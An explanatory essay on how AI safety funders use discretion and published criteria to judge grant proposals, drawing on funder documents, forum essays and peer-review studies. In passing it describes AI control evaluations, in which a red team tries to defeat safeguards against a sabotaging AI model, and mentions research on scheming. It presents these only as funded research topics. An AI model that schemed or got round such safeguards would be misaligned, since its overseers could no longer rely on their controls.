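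However, this fault comes from adding up capped scores, and a funder could avoid it by asking reviewers to estimate both quantities and multiply them. Karnofsky also used written criteria, since Open Philanthropy judged opportunities by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring). He rejected the idea that a grant must look convincing to an outsider who applies those criteria.

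Karnofsky's historical examples, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, show that long shots sometimes succeed, but not that funders find more of them by using discretion than by other methods. He also acknowledges possible survivorship bias. A closer example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Hazell quotes Berger's account of a $250,000 grant in 2019, when the programme was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time. It would probably have scored badly on a rubric that rewarded past achievements. But it is easy to explain how training engineers to work on AI safety could have an impact, so MATS is weak evidence about heterodox research.

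### Freedom to prefer the familiar

A grantmaker who can fund an idea without justifying the decision can also reject one that way. Karnofsky acknowledges the danger, writing that his staff were often friends with the people best placed to advise them or receive grants, and that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources). He did not bar friends from advising him or seeking support, because he would have lost some of the views he valued most. Instead, staff told decision-makers about their connections and looked for counterarguments. In August 2017 the organisation stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with its partners, so outsiders lost one way to judge how well those precautions worked.

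Grantmakers can have good reasons to prefer people they know. In *some ways i think about evaluating grant applications*, an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives "bonus points" to applicants they already know and think well of. Knowing how someone thinks is stronger evidence than what a stranger can put in an application, which is Stein's point about soft information, but evaluators have this evidence only for people they have met. The same evaluator likes giving outsiders their first funding if they can show results, and prefers concrete or technically demanding work to theoretical writing. An unknown theorist would therefore benefit from this evaluator's discretion only if she had already produced something impressive.

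Grantmakers can also give too much weight to each other's refusals. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) warns that if nobody else will fund a project, the others may know something bad about it, and he recommends asking them. Suppose half of all unusual projects are good, and any grantmaker funds a good one half the time and a bad one a fifth of the time. After three independent refusals, the chance that a project is good falls from 50 percent to about 20 percent. But if all three grantmakers relied on one colleague's opinion, their refusals provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance should be about 38 percent. A fourth grantmaker who doesn't realise they shared a source will underrate the project by almost half. This kind of shared reliance seems quite likely in a field with so few grantmakers, who regularly advise one another.

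### What happens when applicants aim at the criteria

Grantmakers who resist written criteria often cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. For example, a funder might notice that its best grantees could all explain how their work would reduce risk, and start requiring that explanation from applicants. Applicants without a good explanation would then invent one, making the explanations a less reliable sign of a good grantee.

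Elizabeth (2023), in *Grant applications and grand narratives*, describes this from an applicant's side. Three funds had asked her how her projects would affect the world or humanity's long-term prospects. She thought her project to give nutrition tests to vegans in the effective altruism movement was good, but next to that question it felt "small and sad", and she was tempted to claim more than she believed. She points out that people who don't mind lying are best at answering such questions. In another application, for a literature review on stimulants, she found she had added a protocol for personal drug trials that she had no wish to develop. She removed it before applying.

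A written question didn't remove the advantage of knowing the grantmakers either. Elizabeth once won a grant after writing only that the project would improve the community's reasoning, without saying why that mattered. She felt able to do this because she had a good idea of how the judges thought and knew they would ask if they wanted more. One commenter replied that applicants exaggerate under any system, and that experienced reviewers look for careful estimates. That is probably true, but reviewers can't correct for people who never apply. Elizabeth says she doesn't know how typical her experience is.

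Even an honest applicant has to decide how to spend her time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may drill the skills on the test and neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking. The paper proves that rewarding one task becomes less attractive as the competing tasks get harder to measure. Sometimes the employer does best by paying a fixed wage, even with a good measure of one task and a worker who responds strongly to incentives.

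Suppose a theorist has a twelve-month grant for exploratory mathematics about how AI systems form goals. To name a path to impact, she proposed that AI companies could use her results to test their models, and promised a demonstration. The project's value is *a*(12 − *a*), where *a* is the number of months she spends on the demonstration, so an even split is best. She cares about this value as much as the funder does, but each month on the demonstration also improves her chance of renewal, and that improvement is worth *k* to her. She maximises *a*(12 − *a*) + *ka* and chooses *a* = 6 + *k*/2.

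| Renewal benefit per month (*k*) | Months on demonstration | Months on theory | Value of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is *k*²/4, so a small reward for the demonstration does little damage, but a large one destroys the project. She isn't cheating in any of the cases in the table. This suggests that a funder of exploratory theory should give little weight to path to impact, or pay for a fixed period without milestones. Karnofsky's preference for supporting strong leaders with few or no strings attached is close to the second option.

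Theorists also have trouble naming a path to impact. Much of the effect of Elizabeth's nutrition project came from a post about iron, which prompted readers to get tested on their own. She hadn't known at the start that iron would matter so much. She suggests that funders publish a list of intermediate goals that applicants need not justify further, or let someone other than the applicant explain why a project matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis gives some support to the second idea, since they find that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A theorist could work on the mathematics while a colleague who knows the AI companies looks for uses for it.

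### Adding criteria and allowing exceptions

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe answered the objection that written criteria can be gamed. He had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed after several AI safety funders turned it down. One grantmaker had told him that if funders counted meetings with congressional offices, advocates would arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total score reasonably approximated what it wanted. He also proposed letting grantmakers override a score if they explained why in writing.

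Green-Lowe spent five years refereeing grant competitions for homelessness services. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't count. He argues that a shelter can't easily fake such results, because a shelter that gets more people into decent beds has done what the funder wanted.

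Alignment research has few measures that are both easy to check and closely tied to what funders want. A funder can count papers, citations or meetings with AI companies, but a theorist can increase all of these without making a catastrophe less likely. A criterion for "depth of insight" is closer to what the funder wants, but to score it, reviewers must rely on the soft information that the rubric was supposed to replace. Adding criteria still helps somewhat, because a reviewer who has to score depth separately may notice that she dislikes a proposal mainly for its unfamiliar vocabulary, though her judgement of depth is no easier to check.

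Green-Lowe argues that AI governance grantmakers can't have learned much from experience, because outcomes are remote and they rarely find out which grants worked. Whoever writes the rubric has the same problem. In homelessness services, organisers can look at last year's results and change how many points each criterion gets. But if an alignment funder gives path to impact 60 percent of the marks when it should give 20, it may not find out for decades, if ever.

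Numerical estimates have a similar problem. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders could count "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. This would avoid the capped scale that put the strange project second, but the manager later concluded that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative guesses. Green-Lowe thinks a rough number with honest error bars would still be better than no number. Stein-Perlman's team relies heavily on numerical estimates, yet he believes that most people's are "much worse than mere intuition". The disagreement is partly about who does the estimating, so requiring everyone to make estimates could make some grantmakers' decisions worse.

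Overriding the score is the more useful proposal for heterodox researchers, since a grantmaker could fund a low-scoring theorist by describing what the rubric missed. But funding her would take more work than rejecting her, because only funding requires a written defence. Karnofsky wanted to keep this bias out of his staff's decisions. A funder could reduce it by accepting short or uncertain reasons ("I have watched her abandon two bad approaches"), or by letting each grantmaker spend a small share of their budget without giving reasons. The funder would then have a record of which low-scoring projects it had funded, although it would have to wait a long time to learn whether those exceptions were wise.

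### The cost in grantmakers' time

Writing and applying criteria takes time from qualified grantmakers, who are in very short supply. In March 2026, Hazell quickly estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw plausible proposals fail, or wait too long, because nobody could evaluate them properly. Green-Lowe calculated that half a percent of a $100 million grant budget would pay for a couple of full-time employees to work on rubrics. Funders can easily afford that, but qualified people are harder to find than money. Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that his team can take on only so many junior grantmakers before it needs more experienced managers.

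A funder writes its criteria once, so most of the work is in applying them. If two reviewers each spent an extra hour scoring every proposal, a single round of 800 applications, about what the Alignment Project received, would take another 1,600 hours. That is roughly one grantmaker's working year, or by Hazell's estimate 2 to 3 percent of the world's supply of AI safety grantmakers' time.

Clear criteria can also save time by discouraging unsuitable applications. If reviewing an application currently takes six hours and scoring raises this to eight, the funder spends the same total time when a quarter fewer people apply. The benefit depends on who stays away. People with hopeless proposals avoid wasted work, but a theorist who can't name a path to impact may also decide not to apply, and then no grantmaker can override her score.

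Some grantmakers would rather look for projects than score them. Stein-Perlman compares finding a $1 million project that is ten times as good as the funder's minimum with correctly funding one that is 1.5 times as good. The first gains $9 million of value, 18 times the $500,000 gained by the second. If he is right, time spent scoring borderline proposals would be better spent searching for exceptional ones. But he also says that most great ideas come from a grantmaker's network, so if a funder spent less time on scoring, the people who lost out would mostly be those outside its network.

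### Taste and trust

Manifund's 2026 essay *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* treats a grantmaker's judgement and other people's confidence in it as separate needs in grantmaking. "Taste" is the ability to tell good projects from bad ones. "Trust" lets people with money act on someone else's taste, and without it they make no grants. The other needs are money, a supply of promising proposals, and people to do the legwork.

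Arguments about rubrics often conflate taste with trust. A rubric won't give a grantmaker good taste and may be unnecessary for one who has excellent taste. But strangers can't tell which grantmakers have good taste, and published criteria and reasons give them some evidence. Manifund doubts that there is "One True Taste" and suggests that donors ask whether a grantmaker's taste fits their own values. Applicants could ask the same question if grantmakers described their tastes, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluator did. Writing such a description takes a grantmaker an afternoon and leaves her discretion intact, though it gives applicants nothing they can enforce.

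The essay predicts that trust will limit how fast the field can spend its new money, because the existing trust developed within a small group of people who knew each other. Manifund, which sells grantmaking services, suggests that donors could make the final decisions themselves, as on Lightcone Commons, that people with good taste could give away their own money, and that funders could publish proposals, grant amounts and reviews of past grants. The first two suggestions mostly help donors, while publication would also help applicants, who could see what kind of work a grantmaker actually supports.

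Manifund also hopes that grantmakers can earn trust by building a track record. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this works better for investors, because whether customers pay for a company's products eventually shows whether an investor guessed right. A charity has no such test, and the amount it later raises mainly shows how well its first funder predicted what other funders would support. By that measure, a grantmaker who backed a sound but unpopular alignment agenda would look mistaken for as long as the agenda stayed unpopular.

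## What the funders' published criteria commit them to

Several AI safety funders have published what they look for in a proposal, so applicants can check how much each funder has promised them. They would want to know whether the funder published its criteria before people applied, whether it gave each criterion a weight, whether evaluators must score proposals against the criteria, and whether rejected applicants receive reasons and can appeal.

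Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, describes the largest programme with published criteria. The funder, now Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on it in five months. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covers policy work, so it is weaker evidence about technical research. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team previously made grants under the Long-Term Future Fund, explains its method in *Our grantmaking process*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced rules for its 2026 round, and Longview gave two tests for its Emerging Challenges Fund. The UK AI Security Institute set out the rules for the Alignment Project's first round in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and answered applicants' questions in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*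 (2025).

| Programme | Criteria published first? | Weighted? | Must evaluators score against them? | Reasons for refusal? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | Yes | No numbers, but some topics favoured | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Yes, six considerations | No numbers, but three matter most at first | No, "holistic" judgement | Not for most first-stage refusals | Not stated |
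| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Yes, six factors and a check for harm | Not stated | No, one overall score | Not stated | Not stated |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | Yes, as the donor's priorities | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Longview, Emerging Challenges Fund | Yes, two tests | Not stated, but one is compulsory | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK Alignment Project | Yes, five criteria | Not stated, but applicants must pass all five | Yes, though partner funders may use their own | No individual feedback | Not stated |

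"Not stated" means that the funder did not answer the question in its rules or announcement. It may still have an internal score sheet, or staff who answer questions by email.

The closest thing to an appeal is resubmission. AISI let unsuccessful applicants revise their proposals for later rounds, and Open Philanthropy told some applicants to "revise and resubmit", keeping its form open to them for three months after the deadline. Resubmission helps an applicant whose budget was too vague much more than one whose premises the evaluators reject, because the second applicant would have to change her mind or pretend to.

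The Alignment Project gave detailed advice only to the 101 teams that passed the first stage, which UK AISI helped to sharpen their theories of change, plans and budgets. At least 94 percent of the unsuccessful applicants never reached that stage and were not due individual feedback. The institute had scheduled the first-stage results for one week after the deadline, before it knew that it would receive more than 800 applications, each with up to 1,200 words on the problem, the deliverables and the budget. Spending ten minutes on written feedback for each of the 700 or so applicants who missed the shortlist would have taken about 117 hours, or roughly three weeks of one person's work. That seems manageable for a £27 million programme, although the people qualified to write the feedback are scarce.

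### Considerations and rules

Whether a criterion is a rule can be tested by trying to describe a decision that would break it. Coefficient Giving lists six considerations for governance proposals: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. For theory of change, staff ask whether the project has a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk from AI and whether that strategy justifies the proposed activities. But they judge applications "holistically" and describe the list as "non-exhaustive".

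No single decision could conflict with this list. The funders could reject a proposal that does well on all six criteria because they have some other doubt about it, or fund a project with a weak theory of change because they admire the applicant's judgement, and still be following their published method. However, a long run of grants to projects with no theory of change at all would be embarrassing.

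The list still helps applicants. Coefficient Giving tells them that the first three considerations matter most at the first stage and that the initial form should take no more than an hour. A newcomer who knows nobody at the foundation can therefore spend that hour on those three considerations.

The Alignment Project looks stricter. Its five criteria are relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver, and AISI told applicants that they "must pass all criteria to be successful". Funding a project that its reviewers thought infeasible would break that rule. But when asked which criterion mattered most for the shortlist, AISI answered that it evaluates first-stage applications "holistically". The two statements are compatible if reviewers treat each criterion as a minimum and then compare the overall quality of the proposals that pass.

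On that reading, the rule protects taxpayers better than it protects applicants. A project must meet the criteria to win a grant, but even a strong project that meets them all is not guaranteed one. A theorist could meet all five, lose to sixty other projects and have no grounds to claim that the funder broke its rule. She could contest the refusal on its merits only if the rule guaranteed funding to every proposal that met the criteria.

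The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes a modest commitment to applicants who receive a Speculation Grant, a faster grant from a person the fund trusts to make early decisions. It guarantees them a place in the main evaluation, where the fund's recommenders must at least skim their applications. If no recommender opened an application, the fund would have broken this commitment, but the applicant would probably never find out.

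Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the research areas in its technical call, contains some of the most exact criteria. It separates "eligibility criteria" from "nice-to-have criteria" for individual topics. For example, a project on unlearning, or making an AI model forget dangerous information, was eligible only if the researchers would test whether an adversary with full access to the model's internal weights could recover the information. Two reviewers would usually agree on whether a proposal included that test. Control evaluations measure whether safeguards would stop an AI model that was trying to sabotage its developers. A proposal for one needed realistic tasks, a team designing safeguards and a team trying to defeat them.

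Open Philanthropy could be this precise because earlier researchers had worked out how to run such experiments. It set a much looser requirement for entirely new research agendas, asking applicants to make clear how their agenda would avoid or mitigate scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals). That difference is hard to avoid, because nobody can specify the standard experiment for an agenda that doesn't exist yet. As a result, researchers on established topics can check for themselves whether they meet the criteria, while those proposing new agendas depend on a reviewer's opinion of what counts as clear.

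Requiring a pass on every criterion can also hurt unusual proposals. If the pass mark is 2, a project that scores 5 out of 5 for innovation and relevance but 1 for actionability fails. By contrast, ARIA, a British government research agency with its own AI safety programme, expects proposals to "spike", doing very well on some criteria and worse on others, though its reviewers evaluate them all against the same criteria. The programme director then recommends which to fund, taking into account the balance of the whole portfolio. An unorthodox project could benefit from filling a gap in the portfolio, but it could also lose to a weaker project that fills a different gap.

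Funders bind themselves more firmly on procedure. AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor" from its staff, and barred sponsors from the final panel so that they couldn't argue for projects they had helped to write. Coefficient Giving said it planned to answer every first-stage governance application. These promises are easy to check, since an applicant knows whether she got a reply, but they would not have helped an applicant whose idea was rejected on its merits.

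### A vote that names no criterion

A number may contain less information than a list of considerations, even though it can look more like a rule. The ARM Fund lists six factors that its managers value: a clear theory of change, a good track record, room to use more money well, the chance of a very large success, what the grant would teach funders, and effects on the field. They also try to screen out projects that might do harm, for example by speeding up AI progress.

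One manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and scores the proposal as a whole from −5 to +5, rather than scoring these factors separately. Other managers read both the application and the assessment, then add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which it describes as "likely" between 2.5 and 3. The Long-Term Future Fund reportedly voted on the same scale with a threshold of 2.9.

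With three managers, some possible votes are:

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional project | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | Funded | Funded |
| Unusual project with one strong supporter | 5, 3, 0 | 2.7 | Funded | Rejected |
| Unusual project with two strong supporters | 5, 5, −1 | 3.0 | Funded | Funded |

The manager who gave the second project a 0 might have doubted its theory of change, thought the applicant inexperienced, or worried that the project would help AI companies build more capable models. If the fund told the applicant that she had scored 2.7 against a threshold of 2.9, she would learn that the decision was close but not what to fix. She also couldn't tell whether the managers disliked her project or the fund was short of money, because the same scores would have earned her funding at a threshold of 2.5.

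Averaging is not always bad for unusual work. In the third row, two enthusiasts outvote a colleague who thinks the project slightly harmful. A lone enthusiast has less power, because even if she gives a 5, the other two scores must total more than 3.7 for the average to pass 2.9. The choice of investigator probably also matters a good deal, since the others read the first manager's assessment before they vote.

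The threshold constrains people inside the fund. A manager cannot single-handedly get a friend's project funded if her colleagues score it low. Applicants have no similar check on the managers.

The Long-Term Future Fund's vote went out of use when the fund closed, though its successor may have kept the method.

### Topic lists as a filter

Impact criteria concern how much good a project would do. Funders also publish lists of topics, which can exclude an applicant before anyone considers her project's impact. In its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy named 21 research areas. It starred eight favourites, left ten unmarked and put a dagger beside three, for which it would have a "high bar". It encouraged applicants with a choice of topics to avoid those three and, ideally, to pick a starred one.

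The three topics with daggers were new kinds of AI models that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning new agendas for controlling AI far more capable than people. These cover much of what a researcher with unorthodox ideas might propose. Open Philanthropy did not forbid such work. It also expected to fund some research outside all 21 areas, though it gave priority to proposals within them.

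Theory fared better than alternative approaches. One unmarked area was theoretical research on why AI models generalise well or badly from their training and how likely they are to start scheming. A starred area, on estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, could also include mathematical work. But every project had to study large language models or produce insights that might plausibly transfer to them. A mathematician with a general theory of how goals arise in any intelligent system would first have had to argue that it applied to language models. The Alignment Project was more neutral, since AISI said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies.

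Open Philanthropy's treatment of moonshots looks odd given its own description of the problem. It thought there was an important possibility that no current approach would work for superintelligence, and it said that techniques that would still work then seemed to need fundamental research. Yet it advised people who wanted to try something entirely new to consider another topic.

Open Philanthropy may have had a good reason to set a high bar for moonshots. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 10, but their scores are so unreliable that only half of any difference from the average is real. If starred proposals average 5 in true value, one that scores 6 has an expected value of 5.5. If moonshots average 2, a moonshot must score 9 to have the same expected value, because 2 + ½(9 − 2) = 5.5. A high bar would then be the correct response to many weak proposals and unreliable reviewers. But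 if moonshots average 4, the bar should be only 7. Open Philanthropy said that the bar was high, but not how high or how good it thought the typical moonshot was, so applicants had no way to argue that the bar should be lower.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its choices were also "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said that nobody should read them as the objectively most important directions. This comes close to conceding the critics' charge that funding follows what funders already understand. The disclosure is also very useful to outsiders, who might otherwise have spent weeks on a proposal before discovering this preference. The first step was only a 300-word summary, and Open Philanthropy urged people to submit one even if they were unsure.

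Publication also let people argue about the list while applications were still open. Open Philanthropy posted it to the forum LessWrong as *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* and invited comments on its priorities. One commenter, who had co-written a paper on a training method that the list omitted, was sad to see "so little emphasis" on how to build AI systems that do what their developers intend. The commenter considered only one of the 21 areas directly relevant, apart from moonshots and a few that might help indirectly. The missing work included using AI systems to help people supervise other systems during training.

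A second commenter was more enthusiastic about the moonshots but doubted that more research of this kind would help, arguing that AI companies would adopt such methods anyway if they made models more useful and would probably ignore them otherwise. After some discussion, the two agreed that the call left out some promising work on AI debate (training models by having them argue against each other). That work was fairly conventional, so the list could also disappoint people working on established agendas. The exchange is evidence that a published list gives outsiders something specific to criticise, but not that their criticism changed any grants.

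In its governance call, Coefficient Giving said it expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its AI staff, but also that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its grantmaking would probably improve their chances. Both could well be true, since a critic who understands the funder's perspective can explain where she disagrees with it. A researcher from another field who has never read the relevant blog posts will find that harder.

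Topic and impact criteria can also overlap. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, puts impact first among its five criteria. Under its *Assessment Criteria*, impact depends partly on whether a project could be among the most important current work in cooperative AI. A brilliant project on another danger would score badly for impact without anyone having judged it unimportant to the world. That is reasonable for a specialist foundation. A general funder of AI safety that defined impact in terms of its favourite agenda would cause more trouble, because its topic preference would look like a judgement of merit.

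Eligibility rules exclude some applicants before funders apply either kind of criterion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cannot recommend money for an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives a grant on someone else's behalf). The Alignment Project required lead applicants to have an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most PhD students as leaders. AISI did offer to look for hosts for independent researchers. These conditions have ordinary legal and administrative purposes, but they are hardest to meet for people outside institutions. Researchers whose agendas no university or laboratory favours are more likely to be in that group.

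### Asking for a path to impact

An application form can discourage people even when the funder's list of topics does not. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund and another programme, Lightspeed, both asked applicants "What impact will [your project] have on the world?" and for the project's goal, a way to tell whether it had succeeded and a path to impact. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for an organisation's plan for "improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing".

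These questions tempted Elizabeth to inflate her nutrition project. She gives two other examples in *Grant applications and grand narratives*. One friend organised community events because they enjoyed it. Other people thought the events helped researchers who worked on existential risk and urged the friend to apply for money, but the friend felt uncomfortable justifying the events in those terms. Elizabeth also imagines an early application for Guesstimate, a tool for making rough numerical estimates. Its creator could easily have explained what makes such estimates hard and how to make them easier, but would have found it much harder to say what better estimates would do for the world. Elizabeth thinks a grantmaker should have accepted the first explanation without the second.

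One commenter disagreed, arguing that projects with a convincing story about changing the world probably have a better chance of changing it. The commenter's examples included monitoring wastewater for new pandemics and technical AI safety research. Elizabeth replied that only the wastewater monitoring was a project, while most of the other examples were goals that still needed a plan. She would rather fund someone with an accurate understanding of a small problem than someone with a mediocre understanding and a grand vision. The commenter largely accepted this but pointed out that every way of choosing has a drawback. If funders reward careful plans, applicants will plan too much in advance, and if they reward impressive people, they will favour the privileged.

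Another commenter reported bad experiences with grant applications but would not describe them, because the people who assess applications read the site. One remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that a public discussion among people who still need money will understate how many of them are unhappy.

In the most informative reply, Elizabeth herself wrote that she had since learned of a project the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for, even though its benefits were hard to measure. The applicant had named an intermediate goal and left the managers to decide whether it was worth reaching. Elizabeth took this as mild evidence that the technique works and that forms may not need to spell it out. She added that the applicant was reasonably well connected and probably had good references.

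In that case the managers applied their form loosely, which again favours applicants who know they do this. The ARM Fund addresses the problem by stating that it will still fund a sufficiently good project whose case for impact is vague. Elizabeth suggests asking for a project's outcomes at several levels of luck, from the 5th percentile to the 99.9th. A theorist could then write that her work will most likely lead nowhere but has a small chance of mattering enormously, without having to choose one of those as "the" impact.

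Such a theorist would find it harder to pass Longview's test of a "legible theory of change". Excellent mathematics that convinces only a dozen specialists might still fail, because the test measures how widely the case for a project appeals to donors. Longview also considered whether a project would benefit from having many donors, for instance to show its independence from the AI industry. Its grantees met this condition "often, though not always", so it was not a requirement.

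### How much of the money the criteria cover

Published criteria may apply to only part of a funder's grants. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the foundation's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. If its public call spent exactly the planned $40 million, that was at most 27 percent of the total. The share may be higher, because Open Philanthropy said it could spend substantially more if it received enough good proposals. In AI governance, Coefficient Giving moved staff away from its open call to look for important gaps themselves. Staff may still use the six considerations in that search, but nobody has promised that they will.

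Several funders can also judge the same proposal. Nine organisations backed the Alignment Project at its launch, and AISI told applicants that each funder might score proposals by its own criteria. An applicant could meet all five published criteria and still be turned down because the partner best placed to pay for her project wanted something else. Coefficient Giving similarly offered to share strong governance proposals with more than 20 other philanthropists, which gives an unusual project more chances, although each philanthropist may judge it by private criteria.

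The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on private judgement even earlier. Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the "speculators", who may remain anonymous. They decide on Speculation Grants by considering the fund's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their "personal rationale". The fund says that more than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That figure doesn't measure an applicant's chances of getting one, because it leaves out applications that weren't evaluated. The fund requires recommenders to view applications without a Speculation Grant, but not to evaluate them. If 1,000 people applied, speculators approved 200 and recommenders chose to evaluate 8 others, 96 percent of the evaluated applications would have had a Speculation Grant, but 80 percent of all applicants would have gone without.

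Funders can also change their published plans. When UK AISI announced its first 60 grants, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. An unsuccessful applicant who had accepted the invitation to revise and reapply might have spent months preparing for a round that never opened. She was not entitled to another round, and the institute may have had good reasons for its decision, but a right to reapply is of little use if the funder can cancel the next round.

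Readers cannot tell from these rules how evaluators decided. A reviewer might follow the criteria closely, or choose first and consult them afterwards to write up the decision. Open Philanthropy could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many proposals it received and funded in each of its 21 areas. Suppose it had funded 20 percent of the proposals on starred topics and 3 percent of the moonshots. Applicants would then know roughly how selective it had been, but not whether the moonshots were worse or the reviewers were less familiar with them. To separate those explanations, someone would have to give the same proposals to evaluators with different instructions.

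## Experiments on evaluators who must state their criteria

Psychologists have run that kind of comparison on hiring decisions. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to judge applicants for jobs with a strong gender stereotype, such as police chief. Each applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. The researchers varied whether each set of credentials came with a man's or a woman's name.

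Participants tended to favour the man for police chief. They saw the same strengths in him as in a woman with the same background, but they treated whichever credentials he had as the ones a police chief needs. For a post in women's studies, the same thing happened in the woman's favour. In the final study, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

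Everyone in these studies stated criteria, but the participants who discriminated stated theirs after meeting the applicant, when they could still adjust them to suit a preference. Requiring grantmakers to write down their reasons after they decide would therefore probably not prevent this kind of favouritism. An unweighted list of considerations, such as Coefficient Giving's, may not prevent it either, since a grantmaker can still choose which consideration matters most after reading the proposal. She would have to fix the weights before opening the applications to rule that out.

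People who inflate a preferred candidate's qualifications may not notice that they are doing it. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which participants overvalued their preferred candidate's qualifications relative to a competitor's, which let them appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. If grantmakers behave the same way, asking them to disclose their friendships won't catch the problem, because they will sincerely believe that a friend's project won on its merits. The studies also included participants who wanted to favour an outside group. A grantmaker who favours unpopular agendas could likewise find reasons to fund one, and fixed weights would prevent that too.

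It is less clear how well the hiring results hold up. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, returned to this line of work and compared four competing explanations, including the possibilities that participants act on liberal political motives or see through the study. The paper also describes a repeat of Uhlmann's experiments on American attitudes to work, with more than 5,000 people in four countries. One of the three main effects did not appear, and the other two also appeared outside the United States, where his theory predicted they wouldn't. People recruited at another time or place might not favour a male police chief, so the original studies are a poor guide to how much favouritism early criteria would remove from grantmaking. The general mechanism is still plausible, since it needs only an evaluator with a preference and criteria loose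 enough to accommodate it.

### One scoring scheme, many readings

Fixed criteria restrain an evaluator only if they largely determine the score. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks reviewers to score each proposal from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) for its significance, innovation, approach, investigator and research environment, and for its overall impact. Pier, Brauer and colleagues re-created this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). The reviewers had the same instructions, but their scores and written critiques showed no agreement about which applications were better.

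The reviewers also disagreed about how to turn a list of strengths and weaknesses into a number. One might give a 2 to a proposal with three weaknesses, while another might give it a 5. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a member of the team who was surprised by this because individual reviewers were "internally consistent". Each reviewer followed a standard that was partly their own, so an applicant would learn little from comparing her 5 with someone else's 2 unless the same person had scored both.

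Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. The project assembled four mock panels, and Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report their agreement on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Panel members had 71 exchanges about what a given score ought to mean, lasting about half an hour in total, and the panels that spent longer on this converged more. With only four panels, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. But the gap between 0.67 and −0.05 suggests that each panel worked out its own version of the official scale. An observer of a single panel would have seen its members apply one standard fairly consistently, and could not have known that other panels were applying different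 ones.

The finding of no agreement has a serious weakness, however. All 25 applications were good enough that NIH eventually funded them, and reviewers find it harder to agree about proposals of similar quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical applications that included the weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. For a single reviewer, it was 0.37 across all 72 applications, but estimates fell as low as zero when they looked only at the best ones.

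A larger NIH study gives a result between these two. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists each review three of 48 proposals, so about 26 people read each one. NIH had rejected half of the proposals in the form reviewers saw, but later funded revised versions. For overall impact, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

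If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, a standard formula puts the reliability of *k* reviewers' average score at *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The table uses this formula to show how much extra reviewers help in both studies. It also estimates how often two separate panels would rank a random pair of proposals in the same order, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Panels that ranked proposals at random would agree 50 percent of the time.

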